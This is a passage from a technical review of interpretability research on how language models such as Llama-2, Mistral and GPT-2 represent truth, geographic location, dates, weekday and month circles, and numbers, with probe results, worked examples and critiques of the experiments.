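However, joint training can also succeed when the tasks share no truth direction. Suppose that truth lies along (1,0,0) in one task and along (0,1,0) in another, and that neither task varies along the other's axis. The direction (1,1,0) then separates true from false perfectly in both, although the model has no common representation of truth. In a third task, where truth lies along (0,0,1), it gives every statement the same score. Azizian and colleagues found something close to this in the models' own answers, where a probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. Ying and colleagues say that their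 general directions may also be only sums of specific ones.

A direction that works on a domain absent from its training data is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared truth direction than one trained on all the domains together. There is good evidence of this kind for a direction shared by the five types of given claims, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that training on a broader range of data helps. Adding sycophantic answers to the training data produces a direction that works for sycophantic lying, but this is far from showing that one truth direction covers both sycophantic lying and the given claims.

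The hypothesis also fits almost any pattern of transfer, because a general direction can explain a success and a specific one can explain a failure. It does not predict that a probe that works on two joined facts about cities will fail on a task that requires counting three of them, since both tasks concern empirical truth in one subject. It also does not address the loss of separability that Haller and colleagues measured with freshly trained probes. Ying and colleagues did not test honest mistakes in the model's own answers, where Azizian and colleagues found the failures.

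## Places and dates in Llama-2

Unlike the truth of a statement, which has only two values, the latitude and longitude of a place and the date of an event lie on a numerical scale. If a model has a direction for such a quantity, projecting the activations for thousands of names onto it should put the names in the right order and at roughly the right distances from one another. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for such directions in the three sizes of Llama-2 and tried to draw a map of the world from the models' activations.

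### Six lists of names

They compiled three lists of places and three lists of people, works and headlines with dates. The dates are years of death for historical figures (1000 BC to AD 2000), release dates for songs, films and books (1950 to 2020) and publication dates for *New York Times* headlines (2010 to 2020). The last three columns give the R² of a ridge probe on held-out names, at 60% of each model's depth:

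| Dataset | Names | Example | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | Stephen King's It | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
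| Headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The probe used the activation at the last token of each name. Its R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better on every dataset. If the headlines were spread evenly over ten years, an R² of 0.75 would mean a typical error of about a year and a half.

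The lists favour well-known names. Gurnee and Tegmark kept only world places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years, and the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. Some names also contain part of the answer. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". The researchers changed this to "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the state's name. But attention can still carry "Iowa" forward to "County", so the probe can estimate the locations of these places even if the model hasn't stored them.

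The New York City dataset has by far the lowest scores, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of the city's bridges, schools and churches are obscure. They suggest that a large enough model could eventually form a detailed map of a single city. Garg reproduced the 7B model's score on this dataset almost exactly (0.218 against 0.219) and argues that scores this low cannot be distinguished from the effect of cues in the names.

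Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, also probed the world places in many older and smaller models, including GPT-2, Pythia and BERT. Even tiny models gave a recognisable map, and R² rose steadily with size. Larger models have longer activations, which might themselves help a probe. To test this, the researchers joined each activation to a copy of itself, which made the probes slightly worse. This is a weak control because a linear probe can't compute anything from two copies of a vector that it couldn't compute from one.

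Godey and colleagues also found larger errors for places further south. Larger Pythia models had smaller errors on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries. Countries named more often in the training text tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was mild. The population of a place made no difference.

### Nonlinear probes, prompts and capitals

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the coordinates are linear by comparing their linear probes with small neural networks that had 256 hidden units. Across three models and six datasets, the networks raised R² by at most 0.02, and in half of the 18 comparisons they did worse. A linear probe therefore recovers almost everything that this kind of network could. The model's internal map could still be curved. Karkada and colleagues show that word statistics alone can produce curved maps and timelines from which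 linear probes still recover coordinates.

Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name, or telling it that the place was in the United States, made almost no difference to R². The model seems to recall where a place is whether or not it is prompted to. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² by a surprising amount, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less. Capitals probably break a familiar name into unfamiliar tokens, which makes the name harder for the model to recognise.

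The only change that clearly helped was adding a full stop to the end of each headline and probing there instead of on the last word. This fits the evidence from studies of sentiment and truth that models collect information about a clause at its closing punctuation.

### A map made of country features

Gurnee and Tegmark used block holdouts to address the objection that a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe would then predict latitude by adding up country features, each weighted by its country's average latitude.

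Take Lille (51° north) and Marseille (43° north) in France, and Lodwar (3° north) and Nairobi (1° south) in Kenya. Suppose that the activation for every French place contains a vector f of length 1, that the activation for every Kenyan place contains a vector k of length 1 at right angles to f, and that the activations contain nothing else about location. The best latitude probe is

θ = 47f + 1k,

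because 47 and 1 are the average latitudes of the two pairs. The probe puts both French cities at 47° and both Kenyan cities at 1°. Its squared errors add up to 40, while the squared distances from the overall mean of 24 add up to 2,156, so R² is 0.98. New cities in the two countries would also score well.

These activations don't encode that France is north of Kenya. The latitudes 47 and 1 came from the labels, and the probe would have fitted just as well if the labels had put France on the equator and Kenya at 47°. A high R² on randomly held-out places therefore cannot show whether a model encodes where places are or only which country they are in.

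### Leaving out countries and centuries

Leaving a whole country out of the training data distinguishes the two possibilities. In the example, if Kenya is left out, the vector k never appears in the training data, so ridge regression gives it no weight. The probe would then predict the average training latitude for every Kenyan city. If the model instead has a latitude direction that all countries share, the probe could learn it from the other countries and place the Kenyan cities correctly.

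Gurnee and Tegmark scored this test with a proximity error. Nairobi's error, for example, is the fraction of places whose predicted locations are closer to the real Nairobi than Nairobi's predicted location is. An error of 0.07 means 7% of the places are closer, and random guessing gives 0.5. The measure adjusts for how crowded a region is, because being off by 500 km matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia.

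They left out each country, state, borough, century, decade or year in turn. They also left out whole types of item, such as all natural landmarks or all books. The table gives the average errors for the 70B model:

| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
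| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for a country more than doubles when that country is left out of the probe's training data, but at 0.164 it is still far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A stricter comparison is with a probe built from isolated country features, which would put the missing country at the centre of its training data. If places were spread evenly over a disc and the probe located all the others correctly, this would give an average error of about 0.29. The measured error is clearly lower, so isolated country features can't be the whole explanation.

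A probe could use features for larger regions to place a country missing from its training data. If a model had one feature for East Africa and another for the tropics, the probe could learn their weights from Uganda and Tanzania and apply them to Kenya. Gurnee and Tegmark concede that a hierarchy of such features would pass their test. When they plotted the predictions for missing countries, these generally lay in the right direction from the centre but at the wrong distance. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees, but a mixture of regional features could produce the same plots.

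For New York, the error of 0.433 is close to random, so the probe learned almost nothing about one borough from the other four. For historical figures, leaving out a century made almost no difference. But a missing century is an easier test than a missing country, because the probe has usually been trained on the centuries before and after it. It can interpolate if the names of people who died around 1750 share associations with the names of those who died around 1690 and 1810.

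The tests with missing types also check whether the model has one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, which the probe adds together. Probes trained without a type still located its members fairly well, so the types must share much of their spatial information. Entertainment is the main exception, though probes trained without it still put the works in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the probe got the overall offset wrong because songs, films and books are not equally common in every period.

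### Fewer weights for the probe

A probe on the 70B model has 8,192 weights per coordinate, so it can memorise a great deal. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on only the first few principal components of the activations.

The probes needed far fewer components to predict the order of places and dates accurately than to predict their exact values. Gurnee and Tegmark measured order with the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks and ignores distances. If three cities at 10°, 20° and 60° north receive predictions of 1, 2 and 3, the Spearman correlation is perfect even though the predictions are far from the true latitudes. They infer that location and date account for enough variation to appear among the top dozen or so components, and that the probe needs its other weights to convert the model's scale into degrees or years.

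This is evidence against the idea that the probes extract location from tiny variations that the model doesn't use. It doesn't resolve the objection about countries, because a feature for a continent or a large country would also account for a lot of variation.

### Features for states and decades

A later method searches for the features directly. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reused the entertainment and US datasets with Llama-2-7B. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as latitude. Modell's probe chooses the target as well, by looking for the functions of location that a linear probe can predict best:

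minimise Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²,

where xᵢ is the activation for a place, zᵢ is its location and f is any reasonably smooth function with mean 0 and variance 1. The constraint on the variance prevents the trivial solution f = 0. After finding the best function, the method looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. The result could be latitude, but it could also be a function that is high in Texas and low everywhere else.

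For release dates, the best function was almost exactly the year, so the direction Gurnee and Tegmark had fitted for the year was also the one the activations express most precisely. For US places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude. Modell then rotated the leading functions so that each was close to zero in most places. Many of the 32 rotated spatial functions singled out individual states, and the five rotated time functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s.

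The features required for the objection therefore do exist, at least for American states. Part of this pattern may come from the rotation, which tends to turn any set of smooth functions into local bumps, but the rotation was not given the state borders. Gurnee and Tegmark had conjectured something between a smooth map and a list of regions, in which a model has reference points at several scales and represents each place as a weighted combination of the nearest ones. A linear probe on such a representation would recover latitude, and state features would also appear.

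### Space and time neurons

Decoding these coordinates and dates doesn't show whether the model uses them. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of use by searching for individual neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with a probe's direction. A neuron in an MLP layer takes the dot product of the activation with its input weights, and the result determines how strongly it adds its output vector to the residual stream. If its input weights point in nearly the same direction as a latitude probe, the neuron computes something close to latitude.

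The researchers found several individual neurons that tracked location or date across all the types of item in a dataset. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers used the probe's labels to find these neurons, but the neurons' weights came from training on text alone. The neurons are therefore better evidence that the model represents place and time than a probe, whose weights are fitted to the labels.

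In the paper's appendix, the researchers intervened on this neuron. They gave the model three prompts, each stating that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", and held the neuron at a fixed value on every token, repeating this for many values. For all three prompts, changing the value changed which decade the model predicted. They compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. The effect is consistent with the model using the neuron to date works, but three prompts are too few to show how reliable the effect is.

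They also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while running the model on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten tokens whose loss increased most. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so an increase of 2 divides this probability by about 7.4.

For one space neuron, all ten tokens came from descriptions of climate. Seven were codes from the Köppen climate classification, such as the one for the tropical savanna around the Brazilian town of Bom Jesus. Climate depends on latitude, so a model could well use latitude to predict these codes. For the other space neuron, half of the ten tokens were the word "Europe", as in a sentence describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. A neuron that only detected whether a place is in Europe would produce the same result.

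For one of the time neurons, seven of the ten passages described singles released between 1991 and 1993, and the missing token began the title of the album. The date may help the model predict the title, but the neuron could equally well be responding to early-1990s pop music. The other time neuron was the one that had changed the predicted decades, but when the researchers set it to zero, only two of the ten worst-affected tokens were digits of a year. Most of the others began titles or names.

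Gurnee and Tegmark call the neurons "very strong evidence" that the model has learned and uses spatial and temporal features. The lists support the weaker conclusion that the neurons matter in some contexts, usually ones related to place or period. They contain only the most extreme cases, with no average effect on questions about places or dates and no comparison with the effect of setting other neurons to zero.

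### Changing a release date or a city

Two later studies intervened on Llama-2-7B more systematically. Modell took 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and added a vector for a chosen year at the last token of the title. The vectors for successive years trace a curve in three dimensions rather than a straight line. The model then completed a sentence about the release date, and Modell measured success by the probability of an answer within two years of the chosen year.

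Steering raised this probability most around layers 8 and 14, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards, presumably because the model has copied the date to later tokens by then. Except for targets in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with some year, so steering didn't simply disrupt the sentence. But success varied a lot with the target year, and Modell reports no comparison with random vectors of the same length. Swapping birth years in the same model also gave Emneby and colleagues only partial control.

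*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested interventions on the attributes of 3,552 cities, including country, language, continent, latitude and longitude. The method learns a part of the activation, usually with many dimensions, and copies it from one city's name to another's. If that part represents the continent, replacing Paris's value with Tokyo's should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia, but leave the language of Paris as French.

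Continent and language could be separated in this way, but latitude and longitude could not. Whatever the researchers copied to change latitude also changed longitude, and vice versa, even when they trained the method specifically to avoid this. Five supervised methods had the same problem. Country and language could not be separated either.

This casts some doubt on the idea that latitude and longitude are independent axes in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes read them along separate directions, but the model may retrieve both numbers together from a representation of the particular city. This explanation is a guess, because Huang and colleagues did not test the probe directions. Little later work has pursued the question. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating concepts inside models, adopted the city data but used only country, continent and language, leaving out the coordinates.

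### Moving cities in smaller models

The first direct response to Gurnee and Tegmark came two months after their paper. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked whether changing a model's internal representation of a city's location changes what the model does. They used cities from 100 countries and two models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion).

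Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, some of theirs measured error as distance along the Earth's surface, which avoids treating 180° east and 180° west as far apart when they are the same line. Their results also differed, with nonlinear probes clearly outperforming linear ones, especially in GPT-Neo. The claim that location is linear may therefore not extend from Llama-2 to smaller models, although the studies also differed in their data and in how they fitted the probes.

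To intervene, Chen and colleagues repeatedly changed the activation h in the direction that reduces the probe's error L:

h becomes h − ∂L/∂h.

For a linear probe with squared error, every such step lies in the plane spanned by the latitude and longitude directions. Reversing the sign of the step moves the city's predicted location away from its true one.

In the first experiment, they trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from the last layer and changed the activations in a middle layer. Moving the activations towards a city's true coordinates raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the predicted country did not change.

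This is less direct than it sounds, because the classifier is not part of the model. The residual stream carries any added vector forward to the last layer even if no layer in between uses it, so a classifier that relies on similar directions could just be detecting the added vector.

The second experiment avoids this problem by using the model's own prediction. The researchers changed GPT-Neo's activation at the end of a city's name in layer 12, then had the model complete a sentence saying that the city "is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550, while 80 steps away from them lowered it almost to zero.

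Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the model was already close to the best it could do, so better coordinates helped little while worse ones did great damage. The size of the edits is another reason to expect a difference. Suppose the probe is linear, L is the squared error and each step changes the error in the predicted coordinates by 10%. After 80 steps towards the truth, an error of 10° shrinks to almost nothing, but after 80 steps away it grows about 2,000-fold, to some 20,000°, far outside the range of real coordinates. An activation changed that much could ruin any prediction, whether or not the model uses coordinates to name countries.

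A random change of equal size would help to tell these explanations apart, but Chen and colleagues report that control only for the classifier. The improvement is very small but statistically reliable, since it recurred over 100 runs. It is better evidence than the collapse that the model uses the representation. A more convincing experiment would move Tokyo's activation to the coordinates of Buenos Aires and check whether GPT-Neo itself completes the sentence with "Argentina". Chen and colleagues tried that move only with the separate classifier, whose prediction did not change.

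### Left, right, above and below

People more often describe where something is relative to something else, as in "The cup is above the table", than by its coordinates on a fixed map. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) looked for linear directions for such relations in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B. They combined 61 household objects with six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind.

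Linear probes identified the spatial relation with 100% accuracy at all three reported layers. This is unsurprising, because every sentence contains the words that name its relation. The arrangement of the directions is more interesting. In a spatial model, the vector for "below" should be the reverse of the one for "above", and the vector for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of those for "above" and "right".

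In the full activation space, it did not hold very well that opposite relations have opposite vectors, or that a diagonal relation's vector is the sum of the vectors for its two simpler relations. At layer 24, the cosine between one relation's vector and the negative of its opposite's was 0.96 for left and right, 0.45 for above and below, and 0.11 for in front and behind. For the four diagonals, the cosine between the sum and the actual vector averaged 0.40. After the researchers projected the vectors onto a few principal components, the cosines were at least 0.98 for all the opposites and averaged 0.99 for the diagonals. But they chose these components to capture the differences between the relation vectors, and the projection discards much of the rest, so the neat geometry describes a small part of each vector.

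Tehenan and colleagues then added the projected directions to the model's activations just before it answered a question about where an object was. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the intended relation, with 100 trials for each:

| Relation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |
| All six | 74.3% |

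The researchers suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens. That does not explain the failure of "behind", which is a single word and did much worse.

They conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text. A simpler explanation is that the vector for "above" just makes the word "above" more likely, which is how Sun and colleagues think emotion directions affect refusals. The experiment can't rule this out, because it scored answers by matching words and included no random vectors for comparison. A better test would use questions whose answers depend on the position but don't name it. For example, if they are right, a model steered towards "above" should also agree that the cup would fall onto the table if nothing held it up.

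## Weekdays, months and years as circles and curves

A ridge probe can predict years from Llama-2's activations, but this doesn't establish that the years lie on a straight line inside the model. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, which can also recover a date from a curve, even a closed loop, if the curve bends through enough dimensions.

### How researchers found the circles

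Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into parts, each with its own direction. Training penalises an autoencoder for using many parts at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar parts instead of two axes. The researchers therefore grouped parts with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted their principal components.

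In layer 7 of GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, another did the same for the months, and a third for the years of the twentieth century. Layer 8 of Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The researchers looked through about 2,000 groups in Mistral and found no other clear case. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

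The researchers call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into two independent quantities or into two features that are never active together. By this standard, latitude and longitude would be two separate features, since knowing one barely helps to predict the other. The two coordinates of a point on a circle constrain each other, because when one is at its maximum the other must be 0. They scored all 1,000 GPT-2 groups on this property, and the three circles they had picked out by eye ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

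### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 to 6 and place day k at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). The last column gives the best prediction of k that a linear probe can make from the two coordinates:

| Day | k | Cosine | Sine | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.8 |
| Wednesday | 2 | −0.22 | 0.97 | 1.2 |
| Thursday | 3 | −0.90 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
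| Friday | 4 | −0.90 | −0.43 | 4.8 |
| Saturday | 5 | −0.22 | −0.97 | 5.2 |
| Sunday | 6 | 0.62 | −0.78 | 4.0 |

The probe reaches an R² of 0.66 but puts the days in the order Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday. No direction can rank them correctly, because the projection onto any direction rises around one half of the circle and falls around the other, and the seven days cover more than half.

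Together, the two coordinates identify the day exactly, because the angle of the point gives k. A linear classifier can also identify the day if it scores each day by the dot product of the given point with that day's point. The score is 1 for the right day and at most 0.62 for any other.

The rule behind word analogies also fails on the circle, because no single offset moves every day to the next. The offset from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still closest to Thursday, followed by Wednesday, rather than Friday.

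### Does the model calculate with the circle?

Engels and colleagues tested the models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", with every starting point and every interval up to a full cycle:

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 did no better than guessing, although it has the circles.

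For Llama and Mistral, the researchers fitted a linear probe that maps the first five principal components at the day's token to the day's point on the circle. They then moved this point to another day's position and set everything else in the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping the entire activation, especially for weekdays. It usually worked better than copying all five components and leaving the rest unchanged. At layer 8 of Mistral, the answer for the new day averaged 2.58 logits above the original answer, which makes it about 13 times as likely. A probe fitted in the plane from the sparse autoencoder gave a lead of 2.01 logits. When the researchers applied the two layer-8 probes at layer 6, the autoencoder probe gave a lead of 2.32 logits, while the principal-component probe had no effect.

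These swaps show that the models read the starting day from this plane, but not that they use its circular shape, since the swaps could work with seven points in any arrangement. The researchers also placed the activation at points all over the plane in layer 5 of Mistral, and the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is better evidence that the model uses the circular shape, but it concerns only how the model identifies the starting day, not how it adds two days to it.

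*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition rather than by rotation, which would turn Monday's point by two sevenths of a circle to reach Wednesday. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converts 14 to February. The addition happens around layer 18 at the last token. The researchers could recover the circle at the input word across layers, but couldn't reliably find one at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

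Activation patching supports this account. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". It gave the month that matched the copied sum about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. When they copied from month questions into addition problems, the model produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. It also gave different numbers for month questions whose sums were 3 and 15. Both sums lead to March, so a position on a twelve-month circle could not distinguish them.

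The result is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving the input month to another point on the circle would also change the number that goes into the sum. But it undermines their suggestion that the circle is the basic unit of the calculation, at least in this model. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require addition, so the calculation may differ in other models or for questions about "four months before July". They also don't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

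### From co-occurrence counts to waves

If the model doesn't need a circle to add months, it may have one because of its training text. Karkada and colleagues start by observing that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. Relative to their overall frequencies, January and February appear near each other about as often as June and July. The researchers call this translation symmetry.

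The dot products of word embeddings approximately reproduce a table of such associations. An eigenvector of this table is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only scaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each coordinate of the embeddings is an eigenvector of length 1 multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

Four seasons are enough to see what happens. Suppose the association is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

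| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the list (1, 0, −1, 0) by this table gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. So is (0, 1, 0, −1). These are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 4, and the faster wave (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0. After scaling, the vectors are

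winter (1, 1, 0), spring (1, 0, 1), summer (1, −1, 0), autumn (1, 0, −1).

Their dot products match the table exactly. The first coordinate is the same for all four seasons, and the other two place them in order around a circle.

The same happens whenever each row of the table is a shifted copy of the row above. Let C(d) be the association between months d apart. Multiplying a wave with n cycles per year by row m of the table gives

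Σ C(d) cos(2πn(m + d)/12) = λₙ cos(2πnm/12), where λₙ = Σ C(d) cos(2πnd/12).

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for d months earlier and d months later. The table therefore only rescales the wave by the factor λₙ.

In Wikipedia, the association falls roughly exponentially with distance. If the coordinate x runs from −1 to 1 over the cycle and the association is proportional to exp(−distance/σ), the amplitude of the nth wave on a finely divided cycle is proportional to

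√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)).

With σ = 1, the second wave has about half the amplitude of the first, and the third wave has about one third the amplitude of the first. The first two principal components therefore show a circle, and the faster waves bend it in further dimensions. In three dimensions, the months form a saddle shape, like a potato crisp.

Historical time does not wrap around (1700 is not close to 2020), so the waves no longer complete whole cycles. The first component rises over most of the period, the second forms an arch, and together they trace an open horseshoe. For places, the waves run across a map in two dimensions. The slowest waves separate one side of the map from the other, and the faster ones bend the map into a curved sheet.

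### Why a linear probe can still read the date

A straight line can be written as a sum of waves. For x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) [sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …].

If the activations contain these waves as separate coordinates, a linear probe only has to learn their weights. One wave gives an R² of 0.61, three give 0.83 and ten give 0.94. For the days of the week, adding waves also improves the fit. A cosine and sine with two cycles per week raise the R² from 0.66 to 0.87, and a pair with three cycles raises it to 1, although the days still lie on a closed loop. The perfect score means little by itself, because six coordinates and an offset can fit any seven numbers. This can't explain a good fit to hundreds of different years with only a few dozen coordinates.

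This theory fits a finding from Llama-2, where probes needed far fewer principal components to put places and dates in order than to predict their exact values. The slow waves give the rough position, and the fast ones add detail. Karkada and colleagues prove that if slower waves always have larger amplitudes, the squared error with r components falls at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places.

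They tested the prediction on word embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 of the years at a time. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. Without a ridge penalty, the error on the other years rose sharply once the number of components reached 60, the point at which the probe could fit every training year exactly. A suitable penalty removed this peak.

### Comparing the theory with real models

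Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the text and compared the predicted curves with embeddings for 25,000 words from Wikipedia. The shapes and the relative sizes of the waves agreed well, though the overall scale usually did not. Unlike the predicted curve, the embeddings' curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that the symmetry breaks down. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

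The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, contained a similar circle for months and a similar curve for years. "May" was also out of place when it was the whole prompt, but when it followed "The month of the year is", the distortion faded over successive layers, a correction that a static embedding can't make. Gemma also gave similar activations to 1735, 1835 and 1935 because it splits years into separate digits, which the theory does not cover.

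For the 48 contiguous American states, the researchers compared maps of the leading components by eye and found that theory, word embeddings and two Google models agreed well. They left out Gemma 2 2B's first component because it mostly separated states with one-token names from those with two-token names.

In the most surprising test, the researchers removed the supposed cause of the circle by setting the association between every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together only by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions from the altered table. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out May), and the dot products of their embeddings were close to the deleted associations.

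The information about the months' order must have come from other words. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite, so other words also show which months are close together. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The eigenvalues for the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the associations between months changes only 144 entries, so in a large vocabulary the deletion barely affects the leading waves.

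The circle therefore doesn't depend on texts that list the months in order. However, the researchers altered only the table of word statistics and didn't train a language model on altered text. The geometry of language models resembles the prediction, but this resemblance doesn't show that word statistics cause that geometry.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the seven weekdays lie on a circle, the positions between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifted it towards Tuesday.

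Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but argue that they don't encode the time of day. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the hour moved a day along the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length outside the plane, along a direction from late to early, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier.

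Gupta and colleagues also gave the model sentences that leave the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between the two days. When they steered the model around the circle from layer 2, its predictions changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle.

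That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because their survey of ordinary text covered only the names of days. Engels and colleagues had found that "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral's circles, and "winter" between December and January, so other words can fall in the gaps. Weekdays are also a discrete concept. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts for later work, so their result does not show whether the curve for years has similar gaps.

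### In what sense time is linear

The probe results for Llama-2 still hold. Projecting its activations onto a direction predicts the year of a death or a song, and researchers can fairly call this a linear representation of time. But it does not show that the model stores time as an amount of one vector, as the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis requires. After a debate about the word "linear", Engels and colleagues added "One-Dimensionally" to their title, which originally ended in "Are Linear". They accept that the circles are linear in the broader sense that each lies in a small flat subspace.

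The difference between a line and a curve matters most for interventions. On a straight timeline, the average of the vectors for 1900 and 2000 would be the vector for 1950, but on a horseshoe it lies inside the bend, away from the vector for any year. Adding increasing amounts of a year probe's direction also moves an activation off the curve, so if the model's answer didn't change, that would not show that the model doesn't use dates. Modell's steering vectors for release dates avoided this problem because they followed a curve.

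## Numbers and numeric attributes

Researchers have mostly studied numbers written in the prompt, as in "37 + 25 =", separately from numbers the model has to recall, as in "In what year was Karl Popper born?" When the numbers are in the prompt, the model only has to work out what the digits stand for. Researchers have proposed several codes for these numbers and disagree about which one models use to calculate. For facts about people and places, they have found a few directions per attribute, but moving an activation along one of these directions often changes other attributes too.

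### Reading numbers with a linear probe

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits. They fitted ridge probes for both numbers in the question and for the model's answer. Because the numbers range from ten to almost ten billion, the probes predicted log₂ of each number, so "linearly" in the title means linear in the logarithm.

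R² was very high at every layer, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the length of a number almost determines its logarithm. If all numbers of a given length are equally likely, counting the digits is enough for an R² of about 0.99. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the probe gave similar predictions for numbers of the same length. By layer 10, the predictions followed the actual values closely. Probes for the numbers in the question also had smaller errors than probes for a random number of the same length, so the activations encode more than the length.

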